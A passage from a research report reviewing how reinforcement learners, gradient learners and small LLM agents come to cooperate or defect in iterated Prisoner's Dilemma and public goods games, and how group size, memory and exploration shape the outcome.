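Q-learners do not always follow this pattern, even without memory. Waltman and Kaymak proved that two such learners can settle on cooperation, depending on how they explore. Their proof assumes that exploration is close to zero and that the learning rate is 1, so each action's value is the last payoff it brought.

Suppose both players have been defecting. Each values defection at P and cooperation at S, the payoff it got the last time it cooperated alone. If both explore in the same round, each gets R from cooperating, which is better than P, so both keep cooperating. A single exploratory defection is enough to end cooperation. The defector gets T, the other player gets S, and within three rounds both are defecting again.

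With ε-greedy exploration, two simultaneous exploratory moves are much rarer than one, so defection wins whatever the payoffs. With Boltzmann exploration, a player is less likely to try an action the worse it looks. Trying cooperation during mutual defection appears to cost P − S, while trying defection during mutual cooperation appears to cost R − P. Cooperation wins if

R − P > 2(P − S),

where the 2 appears because both players must explore at once to escape defection. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the two sides are equal, and the theory gives mutual cooperation a third of the time. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, it predicts defection.

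Waltman and Kaymak then ran simulations with lower learning rates and with exploration that declined over 500,000 rounds. The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, in which both players cooperated in the last round.

| T, R, P, S | Cost ÷ gain | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 | Boltzmann, α = 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 | ε-greedy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 0.13 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 2, 0 | 0.14 | 1 | 49 | 13 | 0 |
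| 10, 6, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 3, 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, changing only the learning rate of the ε-greedy learners reduces cooperation from almost universal to none. In the second row, raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 nearly eliminates cooperation among slow Boltzmann learners. An experiment with one set of parameters is therefore weak evidence about Q-learners in general.

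This cooperation is not an equilibrium, because players without memory cannot punish a defection. The learners cooperate because of what they happened to experience together.

Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learners and SARSA learners that remember the last round. Mutual cooperation became more common with a high learning rate, a low discount factor and a suitable exploration schedule. The low discount factor is surprising because cooperation in equilibrium requires players to care about the future. It suggests these learners may also have cooperated for reasons other than the threat of punishment. Replacing the payoffs with internal rewards also made mutual cooperation more common. These rewards kept the order of the payoffs but made mutual defection (−44.82) far worse than mutual cooperation (1.76) and only slightly better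 than cooperating alone (−46.32).

### From permanent defection to Pavlov

The strongest counter-evidence is *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025), which proves that Q-learners with one round of memory can move from always defecting to Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Two Pavlov players therefore cooperate indefinitely, and if one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

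That single round of punishment has to outweigh the temptation to defect. A player who defects gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so Pavlov can be stable only if

γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

The right-hand side is the cost-to-gain ratio z, so Pavlov needs a discount factor above z. Grim trigger needs only one above z/(1 + z), because its punishment never ends.

The theorems concern self-play, in which one Q-table chooses the actions of both players. The first theorem assumes that there is no exploration, that the initial policy is to defect in every situation, and that both players have just defected. It also requires the initial values to be optimistic, but only within limits:

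- Cooperating after mutual defection must start above P/(1 − γ), the value of defecting forever, and below (P + γR)/(1 − γ²), the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.
- Cooperating after mutual cooperation must start above the value of alternating, and above the initial value of defecting after mutual defection. It must start below R/(1 − γ), the value of cooperating forever.

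In their main experiments, Bertrand and colleagues used T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2, S = 1.8 and γ = 0.6. Defecting forever is then worth 5, alternating 6.5 and cooperating forever 9. The following initial values, chosen for this report as an example, meet the conditions.

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 8 | 8.5 |

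Learning then goes through three phases.

1. Both players defect, because 7 is more than 6. Mutual defection is really worth only 5, so the value of defecting falls towards 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, it drops below 6 after 17 rounds. Cooperation now has the higher value after mutual defection.
2. Both players cooperate and get 3.6 each. After mutual cooperation, however, defection still has the higher value, so they defect in the next round. They now alternate between the two, a policy that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5, and after four more rounds it is below 8.
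3. Cooperation now has the higher value after mutual cooperation as well. Both players keep cooperating, and its value rises from 8 towards 9. The values for the situations in which the players made different moves have not changed, so defection is still the choice there. This is Pavlov.

The learners try cooperation because repeated defection earns less than they estimated, not because they discover by planning that cooperation would be better. The shared table makes both players try it at the same time, which is why they keep cooperating.

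The limits on the initial values matter at each phase. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection started below 5, the players would never stop defecting. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 6.5, they would keep alternating and cooperate 50% of the time. If that value started above 9, it would fall once they cooperated, and the value of defecting could exceed it again. In the examples that Bertrand and colleagues plot, breaking any of the conditions prevents the learners from reaching Pavlov.

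The second theorem allows exploration, under the same conditions on the initial values and with an ε small enough for Pavlov to remain stable. With a small enough learning rate, the learners reach a cooperative policy with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The theorem counts lose-shift, the alternating policy, as cooperative, so it guarantees only that the learners reach either Pavlov or lose-shift.

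Simulations match the theory. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 training runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε. Cooperation was more common when both were small, and it never appeared at ε = 0.2.

They also trained deep Q-learners, using a small neural network in place of the table. Because a network's initial values can't be set directly, they first trained it against a random opponent, which taught it to defect. It then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. In all five runs shown, the learners moved from always defecting towards cooperation, and after about 6,000 training iterations they reached Pavlov.

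Training against the random opponent also creates the necessary optimism. In a table with γ = 0.6, it would give defection a value of 7.25 and cooperation 7.05 in every situation, because the opponent cooperates half the time. Both values are well above 5, the value of mutual defection. They do not meet all of the first theorem's conditions, but working through the updates with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration still leads to Pavlov after nine rounds, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

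### Why some pairs defect and others cooperate

These results do not contradict one another, because the experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Learners | Memory | Cost ÷ gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Two gradient learners | Last round | 1 | Defection |
| Hutter | Two gradient learners | None, but each predicts the other's move | 0.5 | Defection |
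| Waltman and Kaymak | Two Q-learners | None | 0.13 to 1.33 | Cooperation mainly at low ratios, with suitable exploration |
| Bertrand and colleagues | One Q-table playing both sides | Last round | 0.13 | Pavlov |

Relative to what they stood to gain, players gave up about one-eighth as much by cooperating in Bertrand and colleagues' game as in Foerster and colleagues'. When this ratio is 1, Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1, although grim trigger still is. A low ratio should also help gradient learners cooperate. If a player gives up the same amount by cooperating whatever the other does, cooperation is worthwhile only when the other's responsiveness, p − q, exceeds z/((1 + z)γ), where z is the ratio. At γ = 0.96, this threshold falls from 0.52 to 0.12 as the ratio drops from 1 to 1/8, so an untrained partner could more easily be responsive enough by chance. Neither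 gradient study in the table used a ratio below 0.5, so it is unclear whether gradient learners would defect at 1/8.

**Initial values.** Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged but can change what Q-learners do. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs and γ = 0.9, permanent mutual defection is worth −20, so a Q-table that starts at zero is very optimistic. After adding 3 to each payoff, mutual defection is worth 10, and the same table is pessimistic. Starting every table at zero can therefore affect cooperation, perhaps without the experimenter noticing.

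In Bertrand and colleagues' setting, optimistic initial Q-values make the learners explore early on, so a small ε is enough. In Waltman and Kaymak's setting, the exploration rule can determine the outcome.

With a shared Q-table, both players switch actions in the same round. With separate tables, one player will usually be first to try cooperating after mutual defection. It then gets 1.8 instead of the 3.6 it would get if both switched, which makes cooperation look worse. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the main limitation of their analysis, because their proofs depend on it. They also cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time, switching between strategies but mostly playing Pavlov. The theorems therefore show that Q-learning can lead to cooperation, but not how often two separate learners will reach it.

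### Language models as independent learners

Language models allow a newer test because they start with a great deal of knowledge about cooperation and these games. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents based on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They mainly studied whether one agent could steer another's learning, but they also trained pairs of naive learners as a baseline. Each agent read a description of the game and the last round's actions, then answered with a single token. After every 20-round episode, PPO updated each agent separately to increase its own reward.

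In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, both agents averaged 1.00 per round in all five training runs, which is complete mutual defection. The cost-to-gain ratio was 0.5, and the agents remembered enough to play tit for tat, so the result closely matches the one for simple gradient learners. Giving one agent a running count of earlier outcomes in the episode made no difference.

In Chicken, each player earned 2 if both swerved and lost 5 if they collided. If only one swerved, that player got 1 and the other got 3. In each of ten runs, the pair settled into fixed roles, with one agent swerving and the other going straight. Averaged over the runs, each player earned 2.00 ± 0.58. This average equals the payoff for mutual swerving, so on its own it could be mistaken for evidence that the agents had learned to cooperate. The fixed roles also gave the pair the same total as mutual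 swerving (1 + 3 = 2 + 2), so this version of Chicken narrowly fails the condition 2R > T + S in Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma.

A further experiment shows how much the starting point matters. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one agent the running count of earlier outcomes, and it won the better role in four of five runs. The agents' initial habits may explain this better than the extra information does, since in 40% of the first rounds the better-informed agent went straight while the other swerved. The researchers then changed the letters that stood for the other agent's two actions, which changed how often that agent initially chose each one. The better-informed agent now tended to swerve at first, and it yielded in all five runs. This fits the calculation for memoryless learners, in which a small initial difference decides who yields.

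These agents were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason before acting could behave differently. Still, the results show that pretraining on human text does not by itself prevent independent learners from ending in mutual defection.

### Choosing a two-player baseline

In Chicken, the natural baseline for separate learners is one player who cooperates and one who defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if two learners already defect almost all the time, adding players cannot reduce cooperation much further, and cooperation may stay flat across group sizes only because it was already near zero. The additive rule starts from a ratio of 1 with two players, where Foerster and colleagues' learners defected. The interpolation rule with T = 5 has a ratio between 0.5 and 1, where gradient learners also defected.

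An experimenter can detect a harmful effect of group size only if the learners cooperate at least some of the time in the two-player game. A cost-to-gain ratio near 1/8 is a reasonable starting point for Q-learners. The two-player runs should use the same algorithm, memory, initial values and exploration as the larger groups, and the learners should share a table either at every group size or at none. Otherwise, a difference between the two-player and five-player results could come from any of the settings that differ among the studies above.

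## Deciding what each learner remembers and whom it can punish

With two players, a learner always knows who defected, and its next action affects only that player. In a larger group, it may see only that somebody defected, and its response affects everyone. How much this matters depends on the experimenter's choices about what each learner observes, how often it explores, whether it picks one action for the whole group or a separate one for each partner, and how long it keeps the same partners.

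### Checking that cooperation can be an equilibrium

Before training, an experimenter can check whether cooperation could last among players who already cooperate. If everyone follows grim trigger, cooperation can last only if γ ≥ z/(1 + z), where γ is the discount factor and z is the cost-to-gain ratio. Under the additive rule with N players, z is 1/(2N − 3), so the condition becomes γ ≥ 1/(2(N − 1)). The discount factor must be at least 0.25 with three players and 0.125 with five.

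In the shared pot with f = 2, z is 1 − 2/N, so the condition becomes γ ≥ (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)). The threshold is 0.25 with three players and 0.375 with five, and it stays below 0.5 for any number of players.

Most of the experiments described so far used discount factors of 0.9 or more. At these values, full cooperation is an equilibrium in both games at every group size, even though the discount factor it requires falls with group size in one game and rises in the other.

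This test is easy to pass because no punishment in these games is harsher than permanent defection by everyone. Pavlov, the strategy that Q-learners reached in Bertrand and colleagues' two-player experiments, punishes for only one round. In its natural extension to groups, a player cooperates if everyone made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. For this strategy to sustain cooperation, the discount factor γ must exceed the cost-to-gain ratio, as with two players. In the shared pot, that ratio reaches 0.9 with 20 players, so 20 players with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain cooperation with grim trigger but not with Pavlov.

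Learners may not find a cooperative equilibrium even where one exists. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) separate whether the cooperative strategy Pavlov is stable from whether pairs of learners reach it. Stability requires little exploration and a high discount factor. Learning must also lead to Pavlov, which is more likely when it does so from a wide range of starting strategies.

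### How much to remember

The number of situations a learner can face depends on what the experimenter has it remember. If it records which players cooperated in the last round, it can face 2^N situations in a game with N players, which is 4 with two players, 32 with five, 1,024 with ten and over 33 million with 25. If it records only its own last action and the number of others who cooperated, it can face 2N situations, or 4, 10, 20 and 50 for the same group sizes. Remembering two rounds squares these numbers.

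A table-based Q-learner updates one situation per round, so with the full record it could spend an entire training run in situations it has never seen before. A neural network can generalise between similar situations, but it has to learn which ones are similar. If each learner picks one action for the whole group, recording only the number of cooperators loses little, because the learner could not punish one defector alone anyway. Recording only whether everyone cooperated is enough for grim trigger, but it does not distinguish one accidental defection from a general collapse of cooperation.

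Knowing who the other players are can even reduce cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 Q-learners that chose their own partners for the Prisoner's Dilemma. When learners saw only a partner's last action, adding the partner's identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. Son and colleagues explain that defectors could then find the players who always cooperated and avoid those who retaliated. When learners saw the partner's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation was above 50%, and adding identity made no significant difference.

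### Reaching cooperation by chance

Independent learners cannot agree to cooperate, so they have to discover mutual cooperation by chance. If N players act at random, they all cooperate in the same round with probability 2^−N, which is 25% with two players, 3% with five and 0.1% with ten. This is much rarer once they have settled on defection. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, each defector cooperates 5% of the time, so all players cooperate together in one round in 400 with two players and one in 3.2 million with five.

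However, a few players who cooperate at the same time may earn more than they did when everyone defected. The minimum number depends on the payoff rule.

| Payoff rule | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared pot, f = 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Interpolation, T = 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Under the additive rule, two cooperators are always enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and a larger group contains more possible pairs. With the same 5% chance of accidental cooperation, at least two players cooperate in 0.7% of rounds with three players and 8.6% with ten. In the shared pot, the chance of reaching the required number falls from 0.7% to about one in 360,000. As the group grows, learners therefore discover more easily that cooperation can be worthwhile under the additive rule, but less easily in the shared pot. Cooperation may still not last, because defectors earn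 more than cooperators. For example, when two of five players cooperate under the additive rule, each cooperator gets 2 and each defector gets 5.

An older model shows how a chance run of cooperation can become permanent. Macy and Flache introduced it in 2002, and *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated and analysed it. Each of two players has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, the payoff it regards as satisfactory. A payoff above this level makes the player more likely to repeat its action, and a payoff below it makes the player less likely to. The size of the change depends on the learning rate and the gap between the payoff and the aspiration level. The players are independent learners whose only memory of past rounds is their current probabilities.

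With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2, a player is satisfied only after mutual cooperation or after defecting against a cooperator. On average, learning pulls both players towards cooperating 37% of the time. But if both happen to cooperate several times in a row, each becomes more likely to cooperate again, and their probabilities of cooperating can rise to 1 and stay there. Flache and Macy (2002) call this "stochastic collusion" and describe it as a random walk into a self-reinforcing cooperative equilibrium.

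Izquierdo and colleagues studied only two-player games, but a rough calculation suggests that such a walk would be much less likely to succeed with more players. At a learning rate of 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation closes a quarter of the gap between a player's current probability of cooperating and 1. If every player starts at 37%, the chance that they all cooperate in every round from then on is about 1 in 640 for two players, 1 in 16,000 for three and 1 in 10 million for five. Each extra player therefore makes an unbroken run about 25 times less likely. The calculation assumes that mutual cooperation is equally satisfying in every group, and it understates the chance of success because players can recover from an interrupted run.

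Exploration can then disrupt any cooperation the learners have reached. At ε = 1%, the probability that no player explores in a given round is 0.99^N, or 98% with two players and 78% with 25. Half of all exploratory moves are defections, so a group following grim trigger would cooperate for an average of 100 rounds with two players but only 8.5 with 25. Pavlov players can recover from a defection, and would try to cooperate in 99% of rounds with two players and 88% with 25. At ε = 10%, the figures for Pavlov fall to 90% and 28%. Izquierdo and colleagues also found that small amounts of randomness in the players' choices could dramatically change the dynamics of Macy and Flache's model.

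An experimenter could compensate by lowering ε in proportion to 1/N, which keeps the chance of an undisturbed round roughly constant. If ε were 1% with two players, it would be 0.08% with 25. But each learner would then try the alternatives much less often, so it would need more rounds to learn the same amount.

### Punishing one player or the whole group

A player that chooses one action for the whole group cannot punish a defector without also hurting the cooperators. Tcaci and Huyck illustrate this with two tit-for-tat players and one player that always defects. When each player chose a separate action for each partner, the tit-for-tat players kept cooperating with each other and defected only against the third. When each player had one action for everyone, both tit-for-tat players soon stopped cooperating.

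Tcaci and Huyck then placed one Q-learner among 4, 6 or 24 tit-for-tat players for 5,000 rounds. In the version with one action for everyone, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. The table gives the Q-learner's cooperation rate over the last 50 rounds.

| Tit-for-tat partners | Separate action for each partner | One action for all |
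|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 68% |
| 6 | 94% | 48% |
| 24 | 92% | 12% |

The number of partners hardly mattered when the learner could treat each one separately. With one action for all, cooperation fell steeply.

The payoffs explain much of this. Suppose everyone cooperates, and the learner then defects once against k partners. It gains 2 points. Each partner becomes 1/k more likely to defect in the next round, so on average one partner defects, whatever the size of the group. That costs the learner 3 points if it has one partner but only 3/24 of a point if it has 24. The partners also respond to one another's defections, so the damage fades slowly, shrinking by a factor of (k − 1)/k each round. Its total discounted cost is

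3γ/(k − γ(k − 1)),

which is at least 2 when γ ≥ 2k/(2k + 1). For steady cooperation to be the learner's best reply, γ must therefore be at least 0.89 with 4 partners, 0.92 with 6 and 0.98 with 24. With separate actions the threshold is 2/3 for any number of partners. A learner with a discount factor of 0.95 would thus be right to stop cooperating steadily in the largest group. Tcaci and Huyck's own remark that a value such as 0.99 often leads to cooperation with one action for all fits this calculation.

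The same reasoning gives thresholds for the other payoff rules. Each cell below lists the discount factors that sustain full cooperation with 3, 5 and 10 players when everyone follows the column's strategy and plays the same action toward the whole group.

| Payoff rule | Grim trigger | Pavlov | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 0.33, 0.14, 0.06 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.35 |
| Shared pot, f = 2 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.44 | 0.33, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.71, 0.88 |
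| Interpolation, T = 5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | impossible | 0.80, 0.89, 0.95 |

Being unable to single out a defector for punishment does little harm under the additive rule, where one partner's retaliation hurts as much in a large group as in a small one. In the other two games, tit-for-tat players need more patience as the group grows. An experimenter whose learners each play one action against all partners should therefore expect group size to have a larger effect under the interpolation rule than under the additive rule, even if the learners are identical.

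Memory may also account for part of Tcaci and Huyck's result. Their Q-learners remembered two rounds, which gives 64 possible situations with three players. If the Q-table still records every player separately in a group of 25, it has 2^50 situations, about a million billion, and a learner could encounter almost none of them in 5,000 rounds. A learner that treats each partner separately needs to distinguish only 16 situations per partner.

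Most of the players in these experiments followed fixed strategies and were ready to reciprocate from the start. A group of learners only would have to develop reciprocity first, so cooperation would probably be harder to reach. Tcaci and Huyck also tested two Q-learners with one tit-for-tat player that sometimes explored. The learners' cooperation stayed around 80% when they could choose a separate action for each opponent, but fell towards 20% over 500 rounds when they had to choose one action for all. In another run with one action for all, the learners remembered three rounds instead of two and had a high discount factor, and they cooperated 72% of the time. Learners can therefore cooperate even when they cannot punish one player without punishing the other, though this run does not separate the effect of the longer memory from that of the higher discount factor.

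### More learners, still playing in pairs

If players choose separately for each partner, the game is a collection of two-player games. Many studies with hundreds of learners have this form. They are about population size, with group size fixed at two, and their results can be the opposite of those for larger groups.

How long partners stay together seems to matter most in these studies. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes an experiment by Danieli in which people played 300 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation in the last 50 rounds reached 65% in fixed pairs, but only 15% when Danieli randomly re-matched four people after every round. With re-matching, a player who retaliated in the next round had only a one-in-three chance of facing the person who had defected.

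Son and colleagues found a similar pattern with 32 Q-learners placed on networks. In each round, a learner met a randomly chosen neighbour and saw that neighbour's last action. Learners with more neighbours defected more. Most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the probability of a link between any two learners was above 0.2, the level at which each has about six neighbours. The game's cost-to-gain ratio was only 1/4, so weak incentives to cooperate probably don't explain the defection.

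McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, obtained the opposite result. They simulated 1,000 gradient learners with one round of memory and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the pairs were fixed, a few learned to cooperate, but the average payoff across the population ended close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When the researchers randomly re-paired the whole population before every update, the average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation.

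The crucial difference from Danieli's experiment is that each meeting lasted about 10,000 rounds, so players had plenty of time to retaliate against one partner before meeting the next. Changing partners therefore did not weaken punishment, but it did give learners a wider range of partners. Two players in a fixed pair who both reciprocate too little end up defecting, but in a mixed population some players still reward cooperation and punish defection after the early decline, which gives everyone who meets them a reason to cooperate.

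Small subgroups did not reliably reach cooperation, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple rule for how large a subgroup has to be. A population in which everyone starts by always defecting stays that way. The learners calculated the exact gradient of their payoffs, which requires knowing the partner's strategy, but cooperation also emerged with a simpler method, in which a learner tried a small random change and kept it if its payoff rose. Random partners led to the best collective payoff in two-player Snowdrift too, although fixed pairs did as well as random partners in a version where taking turns beat mutual cooperation.

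In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) report that random partners can also reverse defection in simple games whose situation changes over time. They suggest three possible reasons why earlier studies with Q-learners found that random partners lead to defection: Q-learning itself, meetings of only one round, and too little training. Son and colleagues' experiment also used Q-learning and one-round meetings, so it cannot show which one is responsible.

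### Why variety among learners can matter

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) give the most detailed account of how a population can escape defection. They simulated 2,500 gradient learners. Each learner played all the others in pairs, then adjusted its strategy to raise its average payoff. A strategy consisted of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Cooperating cost the player c = 1/2 and gave the partner b = 1, so the cost-to-gain ratio was 1.

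When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population ended up always defecting. When the learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, still averaging 0.2, the population approached generous tit for tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives a defection about half the time.

The result depends on the same kind of threshold as in Foerster and colleagues' two-player game. Each extra act of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by c and brings back b(p − q) in the long run, so it is worthwhile only if the partner's p − q exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 here.

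In a random starting population, p − q averages zero, so every learner does better by cooperating less, and both probabilities start to fall. The fast learners soon defect almost all the time. Forgiving players keep losing to them, so q continues to fall. But p hardly changes, because opponents cooperate so rarely that the response to cooperation makes almost no difference. Slow learners that started with a high p still have most of it at this point, so they stop forgiving defection but still usually return cooperation.

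Soon every learner has a q close to zero, and the outcome depends on how p varies across the population. If enough learners have a p well above 1/2, cooperating gives a higher payoff on average, and p rises throughout the population. Forgiveness then raises payoffs too, and q rises until p − q has fallen to about 1/2. A player's payoff then no longer depends on its own strategy, so no learner has a reason to change. With equal learning rates, the average p at the unforgiving stage was higher than with varied rates, but the highest values were missing, and the population ended up defecting.

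Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates once q had collapsed. A population that had learned at varied rates still became cooperative after they switched every learner to the same low rate, and one that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after they switched it to varied rates. Varied rates therefore matter early on, when they can still preserve the willingness to reciprocate.

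Repeats of the simulation used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, with 25 populations for each combination of benefit-to-cost ratio and variety in learning rates. With 10 learners, some populations cooperated and others defected under the same conditions. With 1,000, nearly all populations under the same conditions ended the same way, and a sharp boundary separated the conditions that led to cooperation from those that led to defection. By chance, some small populations contain enough strong reciprocators for cooperation and others do not, while large populations have close to the expected share. Adding learners can therefore turn occasional cooperation into reliable cooperation or reliable defection, depending on which side of the boundary the conditions are on.

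Random noise in the updates can have the same effect as varied learning rates. With noise, populations with equal rates also approached generous tit for tat. Noise did not help isolated pairs, and 98.9% of 1,000 noisy pairs had fallen below 5% cooperation after 1,240 updates. This is good evidence that a two-player baseline can mislead about a population even when every game has only two players. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reinforcement learners, because Wolfe and Plotkin's learners knew exactly how a change in strategy would affect their payoff against everyone else. It also doesn't show what happens in a single game with many players, where each player's response is spread over the whole group.

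### Sharing one network among all players

To save computation, researchers often train one neural network that every agent uses. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained a shared network for 900 agents on a grid. Each agent played the same action against all four neighbours and received the average payoff from the four games. Cooperation was high when agents explored little during training and fell steadily as exploration increased.

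The pattern was almost the same with 1,600 and 2,500 agents, although larger populations cooperated slightly less when exploration was low. Population size therefore had little effect. The comparison does not test the effect of group size, because every agent had four neighbours in all three cases, so the same number of actions affected each payoff.

Agents that share a network are not independent learners, because one agent's reward can change the behaviour of all 900. All agents in the same situation also switch to cooperation together, like Bertrand and colleagues' two players, who shared a Q-table. The chance that separate learners switch together shrinks quickly as the group grows, so sharing a network could hide one of the main ways group size affects independent learners.

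Weng and Lee partly tested this by dividing the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. These agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define a collapse as cooperation below 55% with one network but below 15% with ten. By that measure the divided population coped better with strong exploration, and they conclude that sharing causes the collapse. This conclusion needs some caution, because the divided agents had less cooperation to lose.

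Another of their changes worked better. They told the agents the current amount of exploration and how far training had progressed. With both signals, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. A neighbour's defection can be random noise early in training and a settled habit later, and an agent that sees only the last round's actions cannot tell which it is. Separate learners face the same ambiguity, and an experimenter could give them the same two signals without telling them anything about the other players' rewards or policies.

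## Adding players to the Prisoner's Dilemma

Few experiments let every player learn and also vary the number of players. Most of these report less cooperation in larger groups, but in several, adding players also makes cooperation less worthwhile, so the fall in cooperation has at least two possible causes. Tcaci and Huyck found a steep decline, but only one player in each of their groups was learning, so their result is weak evidence about groups of learners.

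### Q-learners facing the same bargain

Stimpson and Goodrich trained Q-learners in groups of two, three and ten. They ran 200 trials of 10,000 rounds at each size, with a learning rate of 0.2, a discount factor of 0.9 and Boltzmann exploration. Because they drew a new weight for the selfish goal in each trial, the ratio of private cost to gain has the same distribution at every group size, which makes the effect of size unusually easy to isolate.

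The learners always settled into a stable outcome, usually defection by everyone and occasionally full cooperation. Only the number of players had much effect, while the learning rate, the discount factor and the number of available actions made little difference. Stimpson and Goodrich show the effect of group size as curves of average reward and give no numbers for it in their text, so the firm result is that Q-learners rarely cooperated at any of the three sizes. Cooperation was already infrequent with two players, so it could not fall much further as players were added.

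Cooperation was rare even though most of these games have an equilibrium that supports it. Grim trigger can sustain full cooperation in nine out of ten of the games, and even Pavlov can do so in 47%, but the learners seldom found either strategy.

Stimpson and Goodrich tried giving the learners more memory, either of the whole group's previous actions or of only the total contributed by the others. Neither had a significant effect on how often the learners cooperated. In a group of ten, a learner that records every player's action has 2,048 values to estimate, so 10,000 rounds allow about five updates for each. A learner that records only the total has 20 values and gets about 500 updates for each, so a shortage of experience cannot be the whole explanation for why more memory did not help.

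Defecting punishes each co-player less in larger groups, which may partly explain why cooperation changes with the number of players. In a game with the median ratio of 1, defecting always saves a player 1 point, but it takes 2 points from each co-player with two players, 1 with three and 0.22 with ten.

*Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2020) also moved from two players to three. Each three-player group contained one learner that ignored the past, one that responded to past actions but did not plan ahead, and one full reinforcement learner such as a Q-learner. The reinforcement learners defected most in these groups, while the learners that ignored the past defected most in pairs. Games lasted only 50 or 60 rounds, and the mix of opponents changed along with the group size, so the experiment does not test the effect of adding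 more learners of the same kind.

### Learners that settle for good enough

Stimpson and Goodrich also tested a satisficing learner, which looks for a payoff that is good enough instead of the best one. Like the players in Macy and Flache's model, it is an independent learner with an aspiration level. After each round it does the following:

1. If its payoff was at least as high as its aspiration level, it repeats its action. Otherwise it picks at random from all its actions, including the one it just used.
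2. It moves its aspiration level a small step towards the payoff it received. In the experiments on group size, the step was 1% of the gap.

Aspirations start high, at or above the largest payoff. Suppose two players each have two actions, a selfish weight of 0.6 and a starting aspiration of 1.5. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.25 and the cooperator gets −0.25. No outcome satisfies either player, so both act at random and earn 0.5 on average. Their aspirations drift down, reaching 1 after roughly 70 rounds.

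From then on, mutual cooperation satisfies both players, so once they reach it, they repeat it forever. Defecting alone satisfies the defector, but the cooperator keeps choosing at random and soon defects as well. Both then get 0, which satisfies neither, so both choose at random again. The players reach mutual cooperation after about eight more rounds on average. Their aspirations barely move in that time, and would have to fall all the way to 0 before mutual defection became acceptable.

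The same process is much less reliable with ten players. If the selfish weight is still 0.6, full cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies everyone while aspirations fall from 1 to 0.75, which takes about 70 rounds. Even if all ten players chose at random, they would have only about a 7% chance of all cooperating in at least one of those rounds. Once aspirations have fallen to 0.5, an outcome with eight cooperators and two defectors also satisfies everyone, and the group can settle there instead.

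This fits the results of Stimpson and Goodrich, who ran 500 games for each condition, again drawing the selfish weight at random. Average reward was high in small groups and fell as the number of players grew. With ten players who each had several units to divide, it approached 0.5, half of what full cooperation would give. *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining*, a longer account of the same work, points out that players who choose at random also average 0.5.

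The satisficing learners succeed in small groups, yet they also learn to defect against players who always defect. If everyone else always defects, a satisficing learner's aspiration falls until only full defection is acceptable, and Stimpson and Goodrich prove that it almost certainly settles on defection if aspirations change slowly enough. With four actions and a 1% step, their bound on the chance of any other result is about 1 in 75,000. Because the ratio of cost to gain has the same distribution at every group size, these learners provide the clearest evidence that adding players can itself reduce cooperation. The calculation above suggests that this happens because they have to find an acceptable outcome by chance, and the chance of finding one shrinks quickly with each extra player.

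### Public goods groups of different sizes

Barbosa and colleagues used SARSA learners in a public goods game, with the multiplier f fixed at 2. The learning rate was 0.05 and the discount factor 0.9. They compared four kinds of memory:

- no memory;
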